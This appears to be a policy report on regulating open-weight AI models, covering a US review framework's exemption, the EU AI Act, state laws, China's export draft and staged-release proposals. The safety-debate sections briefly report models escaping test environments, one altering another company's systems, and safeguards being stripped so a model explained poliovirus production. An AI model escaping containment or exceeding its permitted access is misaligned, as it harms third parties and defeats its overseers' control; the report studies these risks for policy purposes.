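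The order does not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models, so under its terms a company planning to publish a model's weights could submit it just as Anthropic or OpenAI could. However, the test measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a dangerous biological virus would not be covered.

Other parts of the order deal with harm from any kind of model. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. He also ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

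The order does not mention CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only a consulting role and has the NSA decide which models are covered. But CAISI was already working with companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to The Next Web. It later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol during that model's restricted preview.

CAISI can also test open-weight models without their developers' cooperation. It assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai published the weights, and it tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still offered it only as a hosted service. The exemption does not prevent such tests, but unless the developer waits for the results, they cannot affect its decision to publish the weights.

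### What is known about the August framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August and went through it with company staff at the White House three days later. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies present. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know its contents only through journalists' sources, most of them anonymous.

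The exemption is well established, because several news organisations reported it, citing people familiar with the policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the most detail, and the table compares its account with the order.

| | Executive order, June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
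| Open-weight models | No separate treatment | Excluded |
| Government access | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with high-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on use by employees |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

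Reports differ on which open models are exempt. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models from American companies, while *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes it as covering open models in general. The difference probably matters little, because the government cannot make a Chinese company join a voluntary scheme. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

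The meaning of "state-of-the-art" matters more. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. If the standard rises with the best hosted models, open-weight models that trail by about five months will rarely meet it, so exempting them changes little. If the standard is a fixed level of hacking ability, open-weight models will eventually reach it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 within about five months, and an American open-weight model that did the same would escape a review that Mythos 5 would have faced.

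The definition of an open model is also unclear. Every open-weight model is closed until its developer publishes the weights, and some developers sell hosted access first. Outsiders do not know whether a promise to publish is enough to exempt a model, or how soon the developer must publish the weights.

### Secrecy, and what has changed since August

The exemption was provisional from the start. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the August meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models to the review later. Because the threshold is classified, the government could also widen or narrow the review without telling the public, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out.

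Critics from both left and right asked for the text. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its own. More than two dozen organisations, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, then wrote to Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret but asks for the standards and procedures to be released.

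The letter also argues that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories. The framework exempts open models, but a developer that cannot read the exemption cannot be sure it applies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Nvidia and Meta, which both publish model weights, did attend.

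On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It plans to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a study of AI risks, including biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The exemption for open-weight models appears to remain in place.

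The task force is also building a system through which AI companies can warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Even if the same reporting rules apply to everyone, companies that host models will have to do more to comply, because a company that has published a model's weights cannot monitor private copies and so has little to report.

### The campaign for open weights

On 24 July, less than two weeks before the White House meeting, Nvidia and other companies published an open letter in support of open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but had joined by 3 August, when the total passed 270. Anthropic was not on the list.

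The letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It speaks favourably of rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and it does not ask for an exemption from testing.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Nvidia sells chips that run open-weight models, so it benefits when more people use those models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the August meeting, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That timing is consistent with MacCarthy's explanation but does not prove it.

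### The case for the exemption

**A test of the original model may not apply to later versions.** Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). The developer of a hosted model controls the model, its safeguards and its release date, so the government can test the same product that customers will use. After a developer publishes weights, other people fine-tune the model, connect it to tools and create thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a federal test could be out of date within days and still give users the impression that the government had approved the model.

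This is a good objection to testing a model's refusals, which later users can remove, but a weaker one to the order's test, which measures hacking ability. Modified models usually keep the original's abilities, so the original's test result indicates at least how capable the variants can be. Testers could also fine-tune the model for hacking before measuring it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

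**Competition with China.** Oktenli argues that China would gain from any policy that made American open models slower and more expensive to release. Large companies could absorb months of compliance costs, but smaller developers and research groups could not. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) adds a safety argument. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and they appeal to users who want low prices or private control. If American developers left the open-weight market, Chinese models with weaker safeguards might spread further. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety.

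These arguments are stronger against a ban than against a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and the model still led Epoch AI's ranking of open-weight models at hacking in October. The framework is also likely to leave out companies with less advanced models, which would spare most small developers even without a special rule for open weights.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that exempting open models could help Chinese open-source companies. American hosted models face a review that the Chinese models competing with them avoid. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution inferred that the administration feared domination by a few closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

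The industry letter argues that open weights let organisations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. Researchers can also inspect the models for weaknesses that outsiders could not find in a hosted service. The June shutdown of Fable 5 strengthened the argument about dependence, because customers lost the model overnight through no fault of their own.

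Some supporters of open models accept testing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), written a year before the exemption, warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent AI from a few companies, but accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and have developers share the results with CAISI. A developer could meet that requirement and still publish the weights, so the wish to avoid dependence on a few companies is a reason to allow publication but not to exempt open-weight models from testing.

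Oktenli would concentrate testing on working systems, because a downloaded model does nothing until someone runs it and becomes more dangerous when a user gives it passwords, internet access and permission to act. The AI Frontiers essay similarly describes other places where people can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can control who receives dangerous material.

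Testing working systems could prevent many accidents. A hospital that plans to let an AI agent manage its records can test the agent with the permissions it will have. But a criminal will not submit a hacking system for inspection, so protection against deliberate attacks has to come from the victims' defences. Those defences improve slowly. By November, maintainers of open-source software had patched only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them in Project Glasswing.

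### The case against

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the reasons for government oversight of hosted models apply equally to open-weight ones. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test because of an error by the testing company, and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from tests that version 1.1 should have had to pass just because people will be able to download it.

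Oktenli instead concludes from such incidents that the companies running closed models should contain them better, since closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused several of the best-known cases that summer. MacCarthy replies that researchers also saw Kimi K3 escape from a test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. The risk of misbehaviour does not seem to depend on whether a developer publishes the weights.

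Publication does matter if officials discover a serious danger after launch, because a host can still withdraw its model but nobody can recall published weights. The industry letter and Hedlin both acknowledge this. It is the strongest reason to include open-weight models, because a bad test result can prevent a dangerous ability from reaching the public only before the weights are published. The exemption limits advance review to models that a company could still withdraw after launch.

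Defenders of the exemption can answer that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, so publishing them adds little danger. The AI Frontiers essay argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, but it predates the large improvements in models' hacking ability in 2026. Publishing a particular model may still add little danger, but somebody has to test the model to find out, and the government could do so during the review.

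MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open-weight Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, although MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct. Supporters of the exemption conclude that safety requirements for such models are pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy responds that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody treats this as a reason to release closed models without any. The comparison is limited because only a model's host can detect and respond to such attacks.

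A review also needs consequences if a model fails. The June order gives officials no power to block a release, and MacCarthy wants Congress to make testing mandatory and ban models that do not pass. The technology reporter Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people download large models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them through cloud companies, which are subject to American law. A ban would therefore keep many businesses and casual users away from a dangerous model. It would do much less to stop a foreign government or criminal group that already has a copy, so MacCarthy also favours cooperation with China. He would also require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules.

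Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objects to the effect on hosted models. According to TechCentral.ie, he wrote that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. He proposes a predictable review process set out in law.

The review's burden on companies depends on how voluntary it really is. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls. Companies have good reason to take that possibility seriously, since export controls had already forced Anthropic's newest models off the market in June.

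### Has any developer published weights to avoid the review?

The exemption gives developers a reason to publish a model's weights, since doing so spares them a government review. No developer is known to have changed its release plans for this reason.

Meta is the closest case. It sold access to Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model from 9 July and by mid-August was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. This was a change of direction, because in 2025 Meta had suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed. But Meta had signed the open-weights letter in July, before news of the exemption, and had published the weights of many earlier models. Ramkumar's sources also thought that Meta might not have to submit even its closed models, in which case publishing the weights would not have spared it the review.

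The companies most affected by the review have not started publishing the weights of their leading models. After the August meeting, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 as hosted models, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra. Both companies make money by selling access, and if they published the weights of their best models, other companies could sell the same models for less. That would probably lose them far more money than a 30-day review. The exemption also gives Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open-weight models, no new reason to do so, because they were unlikely to join the scheme anyway.

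The incentive could matter more for a developer that is undecided about publishing, particularly if the review becomes mandatory or starts causing long delays. OpenAI held back a group of new products while officials finished the framework, according to Ramkumar, and a smaller company might find such a wait harder to withstand. A developer might also try to avoid the review at little cost by promising to publish the weights but selling hosted access for several months first. Whether that would work depends on how the unpublished text defines an open model.

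## EU and state laws that cover open-weight developers

The federal review is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models, but binding laws in the European Union and three US states cover them. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, make no exception for open models. Many open-weight models still fall outside the state laws because they took too little computing power to train. Developers whose models are covered may be in countries where European and American authorities have little power to punish them.

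### What the EU exempts

The AI Act places four basic duties on a "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products with the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. *Article 53* lifts the first two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and information on its use are public, since people who can examine the model need those documents less. The copyright policy and the data summary are still required because people can learn little about the training texts from the weights.

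A provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Open-source providers are also exempt from this duty, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*.

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and must also license the model so that people can use, modify and distribute it. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not meet this requirement. DeepSeek V4-Pro's MIT licence clearly does, because it permits almost any use. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act never defines "open-source", which gives the European Commission some room for interpretation.

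A developer can also lose the exemption by charging money. The Act's explanatory recitals (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) deny the exemption to components that a company sells or otherwise makes money from. Placing components in a public repository does not count as making money from them. On a strict reading, a company like Moonshot might not qualify, because it sells access to the same model whose weights it publishes. Moonshot could argue that its customers pay for the computing and get the weights free.

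### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

A model poses systemic risk, roughly, if it is so capable or so widely used that it could seriously harm health, safety or society across the EU. According to *GPAI models*, a summary of the Act, the law presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual additions or multiplications). The provider must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

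The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must meet these duties and the four basic ones, even if it releases the model under an open licence. Recital 104 explains that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt such a provider. This fits the purpose of the exemption, because public weights can replace a document about how a model works but do not stop someone from using the model in an attack.

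The 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the Act, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it that has them. The power to designate matters for open-weight models because a developer that distils a stronger model can reach a given level of ability with less computing power of its own.

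The duties to report incidents and protect the model achieve less once its weights are public, because the developer cannot monitor private copies or secure a file that anyone can download. The duties to test the model and reduce its risks are more useful, provided the developer carries them out before releasing the weights.

### The Commission's powers and the recall of weights

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

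The Act defines recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them. Recall means any measure that aims to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. The provider of a hosted model can do this by switching the model off. If the weights are on someone else's laptop, the provider cannot disable them, and asking for the file back would not help because the owner could keep a copy.

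The provider of a published model could still delete its download page, ask Hugging Face and cloud companies to stop offering the model, close its own service and warn the users it knows about. These steps might be enough to comply with a recall order, because the definition of a recall depends on a measure's aim, not on how many copies disappear. Like the ban that MacCarthy proposes, they would keep many businesses and new users away from the model but would not affect a criminal who already has a copy.

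The Commission can therefore do the most before the weights are public, but the Act does not require providers to get its approval for a release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. If the training run is long, officials could have weeks or months to ask questions before the weights are published.

### California, New York and Illinois

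All three state laws cover "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The laws place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The definitions in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), do not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. A company "deploys" a model when it makes it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. That clearly includes publishing the weights, since a hosted model is hard to copy. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. It exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research, but not open-source developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*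 (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as generally following the other two, so it probably treats hosted and open-weight models alike too.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
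| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York require every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them, follow it, and summarise the results when it releases a model. The state can punish the company for breaking its framework, but the company largely decides what the framework contains. None of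 these duties requires a developer to keep a dangerous model private.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists penalties for the Illinois law that match New York's. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company at least €15 million.

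Both California and New York allow these civil penalties only against large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations and publishes its weights without the required report breaks the law but faces no fine under these provisions.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model at every step might therefore fall outside the definition, even if it causes over $1 billion in damage.

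The law also contains a form of the marginal-risk test. Information that a model outputs does not count as a catastrophic risk if people can find it in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's open-weight model, which keeps the baseline from rising as more models are released.

Two provisions have little effect on published weights. Large developers must explain how they protect their weights from theft, but this covers only unreleased weights. Unauthorised access to a model's weights is a reportable incident if it leads to death or injury, but downloading a model under an open licence is authorised.

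### Estimating whether a model is covered

A model's training compute can be estimated with the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of active weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For every token, each active weight is used in about two operations to make the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. The formula counts only active weights because many large models use a small share of their weights for each token.

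Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has 32 billion active weights and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

This is about 30 percent of the EU's threshold and 3 percent of the states'. K2 would not count as a systemic risk in the EU unless the Commission designated it as one. The state laws do not apply to it.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but the formula uses only the number active at a time. If K3 uses the same share as K2, about 3.2 percent, then about 90 billion are active. Training K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as many as K2, would take 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. K3 would cross that threshold at 18.5 trillion tokens and the states' threshold at 185 trillion, 12 times as many as Moonshot used for K2. On these assumptions, K3 could easily be a systemic-risk model in the EU but is probably not a frontier model in California.

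The formula leaves out most of the later training, which was extensive for Kimi K3.1 Pro. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer does on an earlier model. If K3 took about 10²⁵ operations, the later training would have to use nine times that many to bring K3.1 Pro under the state laws. K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges, may therefore be exempt from all three laws, despite having the kind of ability they are meant to address.

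Compute is an imperfect measure of danger partly because a developer that distills a model does not have to count the operations another company used to train the teacher model. New York first tried to address this. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original law also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause.

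California's legislators accepted that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The thresholds will also cover more models if they stay the same. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

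### Applying the revenue test

Revenue matters only if a developer's model exceeds the compute threshold. Meta and Alibaba each earn far more than $500 million a year, so either would have the full set of duties if it published a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Meta could then have to publish risk assessments under California law for a model that the federal review does not cover.

Specialised AI companies are harder to classify. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) mentions a report that DeepSeek had raised $15 billion from investors including the Chinese technology company Tencent. That investment does not count as revenue, and Tencent's revenue would count towards DeepSeek's only if one company controlled the other or both had the same owner. A well-funded developer that gives its models away could therefore train a very large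 model and still avoid the heavier duties.

The test also uses the previous year's revenue. If a company earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, and it might have published several powerful models by then.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. That test would have been better at covering open-weight developers, because a company that gives away its models still has to pay to train them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

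### Enforcement against developers abroad

As written, these laws apply to developers anywhere. The AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, and Crowell & Moring conclude that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. New York's law covers models "operating" in the state, which could include a Chinese model that someone there has downloaded and runs at home.

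California could have trouble collecting a fine from a foreign open-weight developer. The attorney general would first have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over a company whose only connection with the state may be a file on a website. If the company had no American assets, the state would then need help from courts in the company's own country. A developer that sells subscriptions to Californians is easier to sue and has more to lose. SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to block the model itself.

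New York's law requires slightly more. A large frontier developer may not deploy a model in the state without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The state can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year. It will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, which a hospital or bank could use to choose its suppliers.

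The EU has a stronger position because it can threaten to cut off access to a large market. A provider of a systemic-risk model must have a representative in the EU even if the model is open-source, which gives officials someone to contact. But a foreign developer that earns nothing in Europe could ignore this requirement and any fine, and its weights would remain available from websites outside the EU.

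### Companies that host or modify open models

The companies that regulators can reach most easily have few duties under these laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to whoever trained the model, so an American cloud company that runs Kimi for its customers has no duty to publish a framework or report an incident. Some proposals would give such distributors duties of their own.

The state laws also usually don't cover a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model. They count the operations used for both the original training and later changes toward a model's total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations itself. Someone who removes the refusals from a frontier model and republishes it therefore takes on none of the original developer's duties.

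The EU reaches a similar result through a different rule. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2, that would be about 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The AI Act's separate rules for finished products in high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, do apply to a European company that builds such a product on an open model.

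### China's draft rules on exporting models

China's government is best placed to control the leading Chinese open-weight developers. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control.

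Stan describes three alternative tests for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion weights, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking test can therefore cover an efficient model that the American compute threshold would miss.

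The proposal nevertheless exempts technology that is already public, and the ministries plan to grant automatic licences for future open-source releases (财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026)). A commerce ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that exporters in such cases could proceed almost as soon as they applied. The spokesperson said that foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API, app or website would not count as an export, but installing it on local computers abroad would. The US Commerce Department took almost the opposite approach in June, when it treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export, under regulations that exempt published software.

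The ministries' stated aims include preventing misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps to find software flaws. It is unclear how officials would apply these categories to a general-purpose model that can do both. The announcement does not require a safety test. Exporters would have to register the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value of an export, which suits a sale to one customer much better than a file that anyone can download.

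By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account did not name Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. In August, before the ministries announced the draft, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argued that China's leaders wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, interprets the October proposal as a sign that the government does not intend to stop open releases now but wants to show that it could. If officials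 stopped granting the licences automatically, they could hold back a model before anyone outside China had a copy, which neither the EU nor the American states can do.

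## Proposals for restricting or staging the release of weights

European and American laws let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. Some researchers and companies want publication to depend on safety tests. Others would pay developers to make open-weight models safer, or regulate the chips, websites and cloud services that people need to run a large model.

### Staged release and verified downloads

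The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed in *Beyond the Binary* that a model's openness should depend on evidence of its safety. Developers would test each model against specific threats before releasing it, and most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without access to the weights. If there were no safe way to release a model, the developer would not release it.

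The proposal leaves national AI safety institutes to develop thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Until the institutes agree on common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that those benchmarks do not measure the risk that concerned Anthropic.

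Verified downloads would work much like access to medical databases such as UK Biobank, where researchers apply for data and agree to protect it. A researcher who has the weights can study a model's internal calculations and fine-tune it freely, which most hosted services do not allow. But the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copy. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within about two weeks.

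The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of copies. If each approved institution has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent with 20 institutions (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 87 percent with 200, about as many organisations as Project Glasswing had in June. Verified downloads are therefore safest for a small group or for a model that will be dangerous only for a short time. *Beyond the Binary* expresses hope that better ways of tracing copies will eventually make wider releases safer, although tracing a leak does not undo it.

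### Assigning models to tiers

Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use each model. Anyone could download Tier 1 models, which are for learning and have limited abilities. Tier 2 models would be for research and development, and identity checks and monitoring would become stricter as the models become more capable. The most capable models would be in Tier 3. Only vetted organisations could use them, and nobody could publish the weights.

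An evaluator would rate a model on four axes:

- **Capability:** training compute, benchmark scores and tests of dangerous abilities. The last of these should matter most in deciding between Tiers 2 and 3.
- **Autonomy:** a scale from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed.
- **Domain:** how much harm the model could do in the field it is designed for or used in, such as defence or biology.
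- **Usage and safety:** what the developer offers the model for, and how well its safeguards work.

The model goes into the highest tier that any axis indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

T is the model's tier, and the other terms are its tiers for capability, autonomy, domain, and usage and safety. A developer therefore cannot get a dangerous model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. Good safety results can widen access within a tier but cannot lower the tier. If users can remove a model's safeguards, the evaluator gives it the narrowest access in its tier or provisionally moves it up a tier. This would affect most open-weight models, because cheap fine-tuning removes their refusals.

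### Where Kimi K3.1 Pro would fall

Kimi K3.1 Pro has no official rating under either scheme, but its test results suggest what rating it would get. The table applies Toh and Jain's criteria.

| Axis | Evidence | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Matched Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges | 3 |
| Autonomy | Completed some 23-step attacks without human help | 3 |
| Domain | General-purpose rather than designed for a dangerous field | 1 or 2 |
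| Usage and safety | Offered for general use; refused none of AISI's tasks | 2 or 3 |

Under Toh and Jain's rules, K3.1 Pro would go into Tier 3, so Moonshot could not publish its weights. The rules apply equally to hosted models, which makes them fairer than rules for only one kind of model but also much stricter. Taken literally, they would end the sale of Fable 5.2 to the general public, because it uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Regulators could avoid this by rating Fable together with its classifiers, which Anthropic controls.

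Under *Beyond the Binary*, access to K3.1 Pro's weights would depend on where the threshold is set. If the threshold were the ability to attack a small company's network without human help, K3.1 Pro would exceed it, and Moonshot could let only credentialed researchers download the weights. If it were the ability to break into a network with no planted weakness, the model could stay open to everyone, since it failed all 12 attempts at AISI's hardest range.

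A university laboratory might therefore get the weights under *Beyond the Binary* but would probably have to use a hosted version under Toh and Jain's scheme. Either proposal could prevent a bank from running K3.1 Pro privately. The bank could instead use an older, less capable open-weight model or send its data to an outside company.

Both schemes need Moonshot or the Chinese government to cooperate. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish anyway and that weights will leak, and expect their tiers only to make both less common. There is good evidence that users can strip safeguards from published weights, but it supports the need for a policy more than it supports either scheme. Nobody has tested whether regulators could assign tiers consistently or keep them up to date.

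### Putting the rules in the chips

Gomes warns that restrictions push people into unsupervised channels, and he is especially concerned about countries with little computing power. He cites research that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 have regions with graphics processors. Many organisations elsewhere cannot train a model or even rent suitable computers in their own country, but they can download a small open-weight model and run it on ordinary servers. He accepts that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of these organisations where somebody can audit their use, so his argument is weaker against a scheme that offers good hosted access.

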